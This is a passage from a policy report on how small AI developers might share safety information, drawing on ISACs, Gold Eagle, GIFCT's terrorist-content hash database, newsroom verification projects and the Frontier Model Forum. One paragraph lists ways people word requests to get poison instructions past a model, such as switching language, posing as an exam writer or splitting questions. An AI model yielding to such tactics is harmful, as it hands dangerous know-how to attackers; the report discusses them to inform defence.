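The collapse in membership gives a rough measure of free-riding. If all members had contributed equally, the MS-ISAC would have lost about 70% of its data when it lost 70% of its members. But it still collected data from roughly 400,000 protected devices, thousands of users of its website filter and nearly 1,100 network sensors, all slight declines according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gilligan said the threat information was as good as before.

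This suggests that the members who left had supplied little of the data, although there are other explanations. Thousands of local governments had neither paid nor canceled by June, and the center had only just begun to disconnect them, so some of their equipment may still have been reporting. Gilligan also has an interest in describing the service favorably, because the center sells memberships. In the autumn of 2025, before the losses were known, he had acknowledged that quality might drop a little.

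This kind of free-riding does limited harm, because a small town that reads alerts but never reports an attack adds almost nothing to the cost of writing them. A member with a sensor contributes automatically, without needing an employee to write reports. Similarly, a company that serves an AI model could use a shared tool to count blocked requests and report the totals automatically, though it would first have to decide what it can share without violating its users' privacy.

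There is more direct evidence from outside ISACs that a few sources supply most of what circulates. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious web domains. Most entries came from existing industry sources. Domains that members submitted often failed an automated quality check, which relied on verdicts from other security products and so tended to reject anything new. Other security systems had already flagged 58% of all the domains when they were listed, but only about 25% of those related to COVID-19, the group's subject. A sharing body seems to add most when it sticks to a subject that commercial firms don't already cover.

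The federal government's free, automated system for exchanging threat indicators depended even more on a few contributors. The DHS inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell 93% between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed the drop largely to one federal agency that had stopped contributing.

### Whether small members can act on what they get

A warning is useful only if its recipient can act on it. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that a significant share of local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. The Center for Internet Security cites a 2024 survey of government organizations in which 73% named lack of money as a concern and 33% named a shortage of security professionals. Attackers have also become faster. The security firm Mandiant found in March 2026 that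 software fixes arrived an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting the flaw, so even an organization that reads every alert has nothing to install during that week.

A small town therefore probably benefits more from services that need no decision from it, such as the website filter, than from extra alerts. Similarly, a small AI developer would probably benefit more from a classifier it can switch on than from a weekly bulletin of new jailbreaks.

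Nobody seems to have compared break-ins at ISAC members with break-ins at similar non-members, which would show how much ISACs help. The MS-ISAC mostly reports its activity. For example, its 2026 summit had 746 registrants and produced 111 recommended steps for improving security, but these numbers don't show whether any town followed the steps. A clearer benefit of membership is that insurers consider it when they sell cyber insurance.

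AI might make up for some of the missing staff. On September 3, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced an AI Cyber Defense Pilot with OpenAI. State and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, including MS-ISAC members of different sizes and skill levels, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the partnership would give smaller teams training and support as well as tools. The partners plan to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot for other public bodies.

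In this arrangement a frontier developer supplies technology and training, and an ISAC supplies the contacts and the knowledge of what small governments need. OpenAI would struggle to build relationships with thousands of towns on its own, and the pilot may also bring it some paying customers. The announcement did not include a number of participants, a budget or a measure of success. A tool that only finds weaknesses adds work for a team that already can't keep up. The pilot is meant to support repairs, so the number of weaknesses participants fix would be a better test than the number they find.

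### The plan for an AI-ISAC

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI. It assigned the work to DHS, CAISI (the government's AI testing center) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information on threats such as autonomous malware and flaws in AI models, and to brief the government, which could then warn everyone else.

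Six months later, the plan was still a draft. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that CISA's Nick Andersen, speaking at an industry event on February 3, 2026, called it a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and knew of no launch date. He said officials were discussing the best approach and wanted to get it right so that companies wouldn't feel the need to set up a parallel group later. The government also wanted to avoid copying what private companies were already doing. The center does not appear to have opened since.

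IT-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for information technology companies, thinks AI threats shouldn't have their own ISAC. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Members need to see all the threats they face, in order of importance, and a center for each technique would split up that view. The paper adds that existing centers know what a given threat means for a hospital or a bank. They also have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government and one another, so officials can already pass on any AI threats they know of. IT-ISAC has its own forums for AI-related threats.

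The IT-ISAC would compete with a new center for members and attention, but its argument is convincing when criminals use AI to attack ordinary organizations. A bank that receives a phishing email written by an AI model still has to block the sender and warn its employees. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop in *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing", but that AI may also change it in a way that calls for new kinds of sharing.

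The argument is weaker when the target is an AI model. A hospital's ISAC has little use for information about a new jailbreak or a customer who repeatedly asks a chatbot about poisons, but other AI developers need it. An existing center could still host a group for AI developers, which would save the cost of a new organization. However, it would need analysts who understand model misuse, and they are scarce. The largest AI companies have meanwhile set up their own information-sharing arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

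### Gold Eagle, the coordination group of July 2026

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Treasury to work with the cyber and defense agencies and AI companies that volunteered to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on July 14 in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

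AI models had begun to find software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Many open-source programs depend on volunteers, who told reporters that AI-generated bug reports were overwhelming them. Several companies might also scan the same popular program while nobody checked a lesser-known one that hospitals relied on.

Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software, including AI, merges duplicate reports, checks whether the flaws are real and ranks them. The university's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the maker of the affected program, and engineers from government and industry work on the fix. The clearinghouse also searches for flaws with closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. When it launched, officials were still building a system to share the findings securely with those who need them,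 according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle therefore differs from the planned AI-ISAC in what it shares. It handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, and its announced purpose does not include jailbreaks, abusive accounts or safety test results. A small AI developer would benefit as any software company does, by learning about security holes in the programs it runs, which intruders could use to steal its model or its users' data. This information would not help the developer make its model refuse harmful requests.

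Experts disagree about whether the clearinghouse will do even its own job well. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, says the private sector is already doing this work and the government should restaff CISA instead. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, and Chainguard's Athena started coordinating the repair of open-source software before the government did.

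Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, sees value in a body that checks reports before they reach overworked volunteers. But she worries that reports could wait weeks or months because the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the funding for enough analysts. She also warns that a single database of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for hackers. A central collection of jailbreaks that still worked would attract thieves for the same reason.

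Companies may also hold back what they find. In *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* (GovCIO Media & Research), Shane Barney, a former government security chief, says firms know little about how they would be protected if they reported a flaw that has no fix yet. The program relies on legal protections in a 2015 law, which Congress had extended only through September 2026. Bob Costello, formerly of CISA, says in the same article that he expects small operators such as local governments to gain the most, because they can't investigate new flaws themselves.

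### What a small AI developer can join

At the launch of Gold Eagle, national cyber director Sean Cairncross said it included developers of open-source AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). He did not name any. The article's American examples of companies offering such models are Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection, none of which resembles a volunteer project. Anthropic has said it will take part in Gold Eagle.

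A small developer can report a flaw like anyone else, but seeing the findings is much harder. The government has published no clear rules on who may see them. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists this among the open questions, along with how long findings would stay among participants and whether a software company could tell its own customers about a flaw. In August, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* described the system as closed to the public. WaterISAC's members can apply for access by email, so an application from a small AI company might succeed, but those members run drinking water systems and have a more obvious claim to be let in.

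In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to reporting attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It explains how companies can share this information voluntarily, what protections apply, and what CISA may do with a report. According to CISA's press release, about 150 specialists from government and industry helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. Stability AI, known for its open-weight image models, was among the companies that endorsed it. Organizations that want to work more closely with CISA can email the agency to join its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the partnership behind the playbook.

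A guide like this needs a well-staffed agency to receive the reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that more than a thousand employees had since left CISA, including experts in AI security. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign that CISA was part of the force. By contrast, an August report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urged the government to name AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge, which would give AI companies access to more federal services and tools.

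The IT-ISAC is probably the most practical choice for a small AI company that wants regular warnings, because it already exists and discusses AI threats. Those warnings would mainly help the company protect its own computers. A two-person team that publishes an open-weight model may have few computers to protect and would still need someone to test the model before release.

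## The terrorist-content database shared by large and small platforms

Social media companies have shared something closer to a ready-made filter, which is more useful than an ISAC's warnings to a company with nobody free to read them. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), now an independent nonprofit. It runs a database of hashes (digital fingerprints) of terrorist images and videos. A photo site with three employees can use it to recognize propaganda that YouTube's specialists found.

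### How a fingerprint survives small changes

A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so an uploader could escape detection by saving the picture again at a lower quality. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Platforms use fairly elaborate versions, but one of the simplest, the difference hash, works on the same principle:

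1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down, which removes color and fine detail.
2. It compares each square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits.
3. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their digits differ. If the count is below a chosen limit, such as 10 out of 64, it reports a match.

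Suppose five neighboring squares have brightness values of 40, 90, 85, 120 and 60. Their digits are 0101. If someone brightens the whole picture by 20, the digits stay the same because every value rises equally. If compression changes the second and third values to 87 and 88, the digits become 0001, which differs from the original in one place and is well within the limit.

A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar. Mirroring or heavily cropping a picture moves everything to different squares, so a hash this simple can fail to match it. For a video, a program can hash frames taken at regular intervals and look for the same sequence elsewhere.

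GIFCT (2025) describes a continuing struggle with people who make new versions of attackers' footage to evade detection. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). One killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers filmed in 2022, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the total.

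### From one platform to another

Suppose specialists at a large video site find a film of an execution. They hash it, check that it fits GIFCT's rules for inclusion, and add the hash to the database with a label such as "glorification of terrorist acts". The film and the name of the person who uploaded it stay with the company. A week later, someone posts a slightly blurred copy on a small video site that is also a GIFCT member. The small site's software hashes the upload, finds the match and sends the film to a moderator, who decides what to do under the site's own rules. Adding a hash to the database never automatically removes anything from another member's platform.

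GIFCT can also coordinate members after an attack, and did so 14 times in 2025. In two of those cases, stabbings in Finland and near Moscow, the attacker had livestreamed the violence and members could share hashes of the footage. In the others, GIFCT mostly passed on information and advice.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven had joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, while X, formerly Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT names 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it, and Anthropic is not on that list. The services belong to fewer than 23 companies because some, such as Facebook and Instagram, have the same owner.

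GIFCT doesn't publish how many of these members add hashes and how many only check uploads against them. Members can comment on one another's hashes, which is a rough sign of how active they are. Only about 2% of hashes had any comments at the end of 2025. As in an ISAC, members that use the hashes without adding any do little harm. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items barely changed. Either most additions were new versions of familiar material or members removed about as many old items as they added.

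### What a platform must do to join

A platform gets access to the database only after it has become a full member and signed an information-sharing agreement. GIFCT's *Membership* page sets six conditions:

| Subject | What the platform must have |
|---|---|
| Rules | A public policy that prohibits terrorism or violent extremism |
| Complaints | A way for users to report content and appeal decisions |
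| Technology | Automated moderation tools, or an interest in using GIFCT's |
| Transparency | Regular public reports that include the number of removals |
| Human rights | A public commitment to the United Nations' principles for business |
| Civil society | Evidence that it seeks to work with outside groups, for instance by consulting them on its policies |

Since 2025 members have also had to pay annual dues, which depend on their tier.

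Applicants don't need to meet all the conditions when they apply, because GIFCT helps them do so. For years it paid Tech Against Terrorism, an organization launched with the support of the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, to advise applicants individually. Its specialists reviewed each platform's policies and enforcement procedures, then recommended changes. They helped JustPaste.it, a small site for sharing text and images, publish its first transparency report. One small platform told Tech Against Terrorism (2021) that the help saved it a lot of research, so it could concentrate on gathering the figures. GIFCT (2022) reported that 14 companies were receiving this mentoring and that four had become members that year.

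GIFCT redesigned the program in late 2024 and has run it with its own staff since 2025. Advisers now also search an applicant's platform for terrorist material and tell the company what they find, so applicants get some practical help before they can use the database. In 2025 three companies published their first transparency reports with GIFCT's help, and six publicly committed to human rights. Tech Against Terrorism still offers free mentoring that leads to membership in its own organization. It also maintains a separate hash list, which covered 213,512 pieces of content according to its *Understanding hash list sizes*.

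Even with this help, the requirements seem to favor companies that are fairly well organized. Of the seven services that joined in 2025, only 4D Hype, a new social and news platform, is obviously small. The others were SoundCloud, GitHub, Snap and the three large companies already mentioned. When GIFCT took over the database from Meta in 2022, it offered to let companies that had used it without being members keep their access if they started working toward membership. It withdrew access from five such companies, which might then have found it harder to spot terrorist videos that GIFCT's members had already identified.

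The companies with the worst problems may also be the least acceptable as members. In GIFCT's 2022 report, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) warned of this dilemma, since the platforms at highest risk would also benefit most from joining. BitChute, a lightly moderated video site, is a likely example. It entered Tech Against Terrorism's mentoring program in 2020 and became a member of that organization in 2022 (Tech Against Terrorism, 2022), but it was not on GIFCT's membership list that year.

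Some of the conditions protect users. A site without an appeals process could delete innocent posts and never find out, and a hostile site could use the database to test which altered videos escape detection. But a site can handle a match responsibly without publishing annual statistics or consulting civil society groups. GIFCT could let applicants start matching once they had a moderator and an appeals process, and give them a deadline for the rest. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse material, built a service called Image Intercept so that smaller companies and startups could use its list of hashes (*Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts*, 2025).

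### Mistakes that spread and contents nobody can inspect

If one member mislabels a video, the mistake can spread to every other member. In 2022 a company told GIFCT that two hashes in the database matched a music video with nothing violent or explicit in it. The member that had added the hashes reviewed them again and removed them.

GIFCT's main protection is that each platform decides for itself how to handle a match. Its figures on errors are encouraging but limited. By 2022, members had commented on 34,014 hashes and judged that 6% fell outside the rules. GIFCT warned against applying this rate to the whole database, because the comments were not a random sample. It also asked several members to check random samples of the hashes they had added, and they reported very few errors. However, these companies were checking their own work, and GIFCT couldn't verify the results because it never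 sees the original content. Sometimes nobody can check a hash, because privacy laws require companies to delete the original after a while, but the hash usually stays in the database.

The IWF has more control over quality than GIFCT. Its own assessors look at every image its analysts find before it goes on the list, and a separate team reviews their decisions, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. GIFCT would need many more staff to do the same, and its members would have to give it the material.

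Outsiders can't inspect the database. In CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen* (2020), several rights groups complained to GIFCT's first director of a persistent lack of transparency and warned that government representatives on GIFCT's advisory committee could bring about censorship without legal process. The danger is greatest for users whose posts look like terrorist content but aren't. Hash matching can't distinguish a propaganda video from a news report or human rights archive that contains exactly the same footage.

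There are reasons for some secrecy. BSR, reviewing a similar program for child safety, noted that publishing details could help people manipulate the system, and suggested showing some information only to selected outsiders. GIFCT moved in this direction in 2024, when it asked START, an American research consortium on terrorism, to lead a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organizations. It promised to carry out START's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. The public reports now break the database down by type of content and by attack. But the 2025 report doesn't include how many matches members found or how many posts they removed as a result, which would be the best evidence that the database works.

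Large companies also have the most say over what counts as terrorist content. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the board, which provides GIFCT's operating budget. Since a rule change in 2024, members can elect up to two more companies to the board. The first two were Discord and Twitch, which are not small either, and the three permanent members can still outvote them. At first, the database accepted only material from groups on a UN sanctions list that covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which left out far-right attackers. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT began to accept attackers' own footage, and it later added their manifestos.

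The shortage of moderators is harder to fix. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among companies and rights experts, warns that small platforms have less capacity to review flagged material, and that Muslims and other closely watched groups are more likely to have content wrongly removed. A site with no moderators might delete every match. Even so, one participant thought that refusing to use these tools would probably do more harm to human rights, especially children's. This seems right for exact copies of an execution video, but a small site would need someone to check the context of a clip that also appears in news reports.

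### What AI developers could copy

An AI company that accepts or generates pictures could use the database much as a photo site does. If someone uploads a frame from an execution video and asks for a recruitment poster based on it, the company can hash the frame and match it to the database before the model responds. Like other filters, this only works if the company runs the model itself.

Hashing is much less useful for text, where a lot of AI misuse takes place. Someone who spreads a video has to keep it recognizable, but someone who wants instructions for making a poison can word the request in any way that gets an answer. They can ask in Welsh, pretend to be writing a chemistry exam, split the request into ten harmless-looking questions or have another AI model write a thousand versions. A list of past requests would miss nearly all of these, so developers need classifiers that work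 on new material. Only about 200 of the 408,000 items in GIFCT's database are texts, partly because its rules allow few kinds of document.

Hashes might still catch jailbreaks that people copy word for word from a forum. Sharing a list of hashes would be less risky than sharing the working jailbreaks themselves, because a thief couldn't easily turn the hashes back into text. For the same reason, a small developer couldn't use the hashes to test its model or train it to refuse.

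Investigators at GIFCT's member companies found hashes too limited and decided they also needed to exchange other signals about people who move between platforms. They drafted a nondisclosure agreement for this purpose. In 2026 GIFCT planned to bring members together to discuss sharing web addresses and tracing users' paths from one service to another. AI companies could use similar arrangements to warn one another about customers banned for seeking help with a weapon. The Global Network Initiative cautions that sharing usernames and similar details is riskier for privacy than sharing hashes and makes it easier to misidentify people. If one AI company wrongly reported a customer, that person could lose access to several companies' services.

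The mentoring would be easier to transfer, because a small AI developer also needs clear rules, a way to receive complaints and someone to ask about difficult cases. But it would cost more than the shared data, because an adviser has to spend time with each developer, while many developers can download the same list. In 2025, GIFCT spent $1,226,367 on member support, compared with $215,588 on the database and incident response together.

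## Newsrooms that verify material together

A local newspaper can rarely afford a specialist in checking online rumors, let alone someone who can tell whether a voice recording is fake. Newsrooms have responded by checking rumors together, so that beginners learn from specialists, and by sending the hardest recordings to outside experts, who analyze them one at a time.

### How CrossCheck handled a rumor

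On January 6, 2017, more than 40 French journalists met in Paris to discuss how to deal with false stories about the coming presidential election. First Draft, a nonprofit that taught journalists to verify online material, called the meeting. At first the journalists doubted that rival newsrooms could work together, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *CrossCheck France*. But by February 27 they had started a joint project, CrossCheck, which ran until just before the final vote in May. More than 100 journalists from 33 newsrooms took part, with ten journalism students as editors. First Draft then commissioned an evaluation from Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty (2017), *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience*.

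CrossCheck began with a three-day boot camp in Normandy. Software companies demonstrated tools that show which posts are spreading unusually fast, and journalists taught one another techniques such as working out where a photo was taken. The journalists then worked from their own newsrooms and talked on Slack. They recorded their work in Check, a program that gives each rumor its own page with a list of questions, such as who created the content and whether it is in its original form.

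One rumor was that Arabic would become compulsory in French primary schools. On the rumor's page in Check, journalists traced it from the French magazine Valeurs actuelles to a Tunisian news site, which had reported an agreement between the two countries' education ministers. They noted that neither article mentioned that Arabic would be optional, like English or German. Someone added a link to a Le Monde article from the previous September about much the same rumor. The verdict was "caution". Any participant could read these steps and see how a more experienced colleague had reached the answer.

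A newsroom that agreed with the work on a rumor could add its logo. Once at least two had done so, an editor wrote a summary, and journalists from the news agency AFP reviewed it before publication. The logos appeared with the article, so each newsroom staked its reputation on the result and had good reason to look at the evidence first. CrossCheck published 67 of these articles, and its partners ran 276 of their own.

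### What journalists and readers said about it

The evaluators interviewed 16 of the journalists and editors. Even those with fact-checking experience said they had learned something, although the most experienced web journalists were less enthusiastic. The boot camp gave the interviewees a foundation, but they found that using the tools every day and discussing real cases on Slack did more to help them retain the techniques. They were proudest that CrossCheck never had to issue a correction.

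First Draft had hoped to learn whether this kind of work teaches verification better than a classroom does. The interviews can't settle that, because there was no comparison group that only took a course. The evaluators also spoke mostly to particularly active journalists, who had probably learned the most.

The evidence from readers is thinner. It comes from 29 survey responses and seven interviews, all with people who had already sent CrossCheck a question or commented on its Facebook page. They trusted the articles more because several newsrooms backed them, and this included some readers with far-right views who distrusted the Paris media. Several had learned to look up a story's source or to be suspicious of shocking headlines, but one said CrossCheck had taught them "to distrust everything".

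### Delay, rivalry and publicity

Participants did this work on top of their normal jobs, and joint sign-off on Slack sometimes came several hours after a request. Some enjoyed the slower pace, but a rumor can spread widely in that time.

Competition was less of a problem than the newsrooms had expected. Journalists compete for scoops and didn't count a corrected rumor as one, so they gave up little by sharing the work. They also avoided a lot of duplication. Speaking to RNZ (2017), First Draft's Claire Wardle asked why 50 journalists in 50 newsrooms should all verify the same fake. AI developers may also give up little by sharing a jailbreak fix, since it probably wins them fewer customers than a more capable model does.

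Some participants worried about free-riding because a few newsrooms did most of the work. One later called this fear "completely false", because local newspapers became active when a rumor concerned their own region. A newsroom that contributes nothing for weeks may still be worth having as a member. But France in 2017 may have been an unusually favorable setting. Journalists there had just watched false stories spread during the American election, and similar projects for the British and German elections had more trouble getting newsrooms to cooperate. The evaluation suggests that CrossCheck would not have gone ahead if planning had taken longer, because senior editors would have had more time to say no.

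A correction can also introduce a rumor to people who had never heard it, so CrossCheck's policy was to ignore rumors that had not reached many people. Its software counted a post's shares and predicted how much attention it would get over the next 24 hours, but the journalists never agreed on a threshold. Early on, they made the mistake of illustrating articles with screenshots of the fakes, which social media sites then displayed automatically to people who might not read the correction. AFP designed a template that made clear the picture was false. First Draft's *Research on CrossCheck journalists and readers suggests positive impact for project* gives the fear of spreading disinformation as a reason for commissioning the evaluation. A group that publishes jailbreaks to warn developers must similarly weigh the value of the warning against the risk of spreading them.

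Choosing what to check was also politically awkward. About 36% of the public's questions concerned Emmanuel Macron, and 8% concerned Marine Le Pen. Journalists feared that correcting every false story about Macron would look like support, but they didn't have enough rumors about the other candidates to balance their coverage.

### Who paid, and what lasted

Google News Lab paid for CrossCheck's website, training and extra staff, and Facebook paid for advertising on its own platform. Neither company interfered with the journalism. But most of the journalists saw the two companies' platforms as the main places where disinformation spread, and some were uneasy about depending on the companies for money and tools. The project closed after the election, although participants wanted to continue and readers still saw many false stories.

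Comprova, a Brazilian project that First Draft helped start with 24 newsrooms before the 2018 election, lasted much longer. Abraji, Brazil's association of investigative journalists, coordinated it and kept it going after the vote. Comprova moved on to rumors about government policy and the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave its members work between elections. It outlived First Draft, which closed in 2022. Having a local organization in charge and a steady supply of cases probably both helped. But its early funding also came from Google and Facebook, so it had to persuade sponsors to pay again in order to continue.

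### Borrowing a forensic expert

CrossCheck's participants could teach one another to trace a photo, but learning to analyze a suspected deepfake (a recording made or altered with AI to mislead people) takes far longer. Detection software doesn't remove the need for specialists. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested such tools on deepfakes that had circulated online and found that even the commercial tools were less accurate than forensic analysts.

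In March 2023 the human rights nonprofit WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to make these analysts available to people who could not hire them. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send in suspicious recordings, and WITNESS passes them to specialists at universities and detection companies. WITNESS then rewrites the findings for readers without technical training (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*).

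One of its early cases came from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In April 2023 a politician from the Bharatiya Janata Party released a 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "machine-generated". Three days later, a second, clearer clip appeared in which he seemed to criticize his party and praise its rival. The news site Rest of World sent both clips to the force, which arranged three independent analyses. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports what each team found.

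| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Human review, then its own software | Too noisy to judge | Authentic, with 87% confidence from the software |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches | Matched at first, then less well, perhaps because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Software and human experts | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

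Rest of World published both the disagreement over the first clip and the agreement on the second. If it had asked only Reality Defender, it might have reported that the first clip was almost certainly fake, and without asking anyone it would have had little to report beyond the minister's denial. The second clip shows why such a desk must also be able to confirm that a recording is real, since politicians can now dismiss embarrassing evidence as AI-generated.

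### How much the experts can handle

During the force's pilot, about 40 experts analyzed dozens of clips, and the force chose six important cases for deeper investigation, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). That is a lot of expertise for few cases, though WITNESS directs it toward some of the hardest. WITNESS's sign-up form, *Expression of interest*, said any expansion would depend on funding and its partners' capacity. WITNESS describes its assessments as timely, but Rest of World's article doesn't say how long the analysis of the two clips took.

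The force also has to leave some cases open. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the cases it analyzed. The share that stayed undecided may be lower, because in 33% of cases experts used other methods, such as examining a file's metadata or tracking the accounts that posted it. Poor sound and background music kept the tools from giving a conclusive answer about a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures. Some experts turn down very low-quality recordings altogether, which is frustrating for a newsroom on deadline but better than giving it a confident wrong answer.

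Experts may lack knowledge that the person asking for help already has. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025), Wojciak and anlen describe a video from a court case against Georgian protesters. Software flagged it as AI, but the experts worked out that someone had only blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around an important detail. When recordings were in languages they didn't speak, however, the same experts couldn't tell whether the software had made a mistake. A local journalist could help by pointing out that a speaker's accent was wrong or that the meeting in a recording never took place.

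The experts benefit too. After the force received noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some teams updated their software to handle background sound. A difficult case from a small newsroom gives a detection company a free test of its product under real conditions, which is one reason to keep answering requests.

### When the public can send in cases

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts recordings from anyone with WhatsApp and screens them before asking outside experts for help. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checking group, launched the unit in March 2024 with support from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, describes the procedure in *Year of elections* (2024). Staff review each audio or video file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit asks its forensic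 partners for an analysis. It then publishes a report, sends it to the person who submitted the file, and shares its analysis with 12 partner media organizations.

The three-tool rule saves the experts from many false alarms, but it can also keep the hardest fakes from reaching them. Suppose the unit runs five tools, each of which flags a given recording with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least three flag it is

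P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each tool wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, fewer than 1% of those recordings reach an expert. If each tool catches 90% of fakes with clear audio, 99% of those fakes reach an expert. But if background noise cuts each tool's success rate to 40%, only 32% of the noisy fakes do. Real tools may also share blind spots, such as a language missing from their training data, in which case a fifth tool adds little. Raina acknowledges that tools struggle with audio, especially over music or noise. The unit could reduce the problem by also sending experts a random sample of the files that fewer than three tools flagged.

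In its first months the unit reviewed hundreds of different files. Some of its findings led to further action as well as a correction. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice generation, banned several users after the unit reported misuse of the company's tools. Tattle, the unit's technical partner, describes in *What is the DAU* (2026) how it has organized the case records for public release so that researchers and newsrooms that never sent in a file can study them.

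### An on-call desk for small AI developers

A volunteer project that discovers its model gives unexpectedly good advice on poisons could use the same kind of help. A desk for such cases would need a coordinator to decide which are urgent and specialists in several fields, since a security expert can't judge a biology answer. It would also need a secure way to receive transcripts and unreleased models, and rules on who may see them, because many of the best specialists work for competitors. Large companies can hire outside testers before a release, but a volunteer project would need a sponsor to pay the experts, and the MS-ISAC's experience suggests that charging members would drive many away. The desk would have to commit to a deadline, because an open-weight builder tired of waiting may publish the model. Two specialists from different organizations could sign off on each finding, and someone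 from the project should work through the tests with them so that the project can run later tests itself. Like WITNESS's force, a new desk could probably investigate only a few cases in depth, so it should start with models that are close to release and might be more dangerous than those already available.

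## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Frontier developers already have a private channel for the kind of findings such a desk would handle. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six agreed to tell one another about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous abilities in their models, but small developers have no access to the channel.

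Members fund the forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, an average of $500,000 per member if fees were the only income. The MS-ISAC's federal agreement was worth about 16 times the forum's revenue. The forum can manage with less because its members have their own security teams, but a body of this size couldn't advise hundreds of small developers.

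### What the members share and how they may use it

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what members could share and to set up legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

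The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it | Who the attackers are, how they get in, what traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting without human control |

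Many everyday problems fall outside these categories. For example, a small developer trying to stop its image model from producing sexual deepfakes would find little useful information in the channel, even if the forum let it in.

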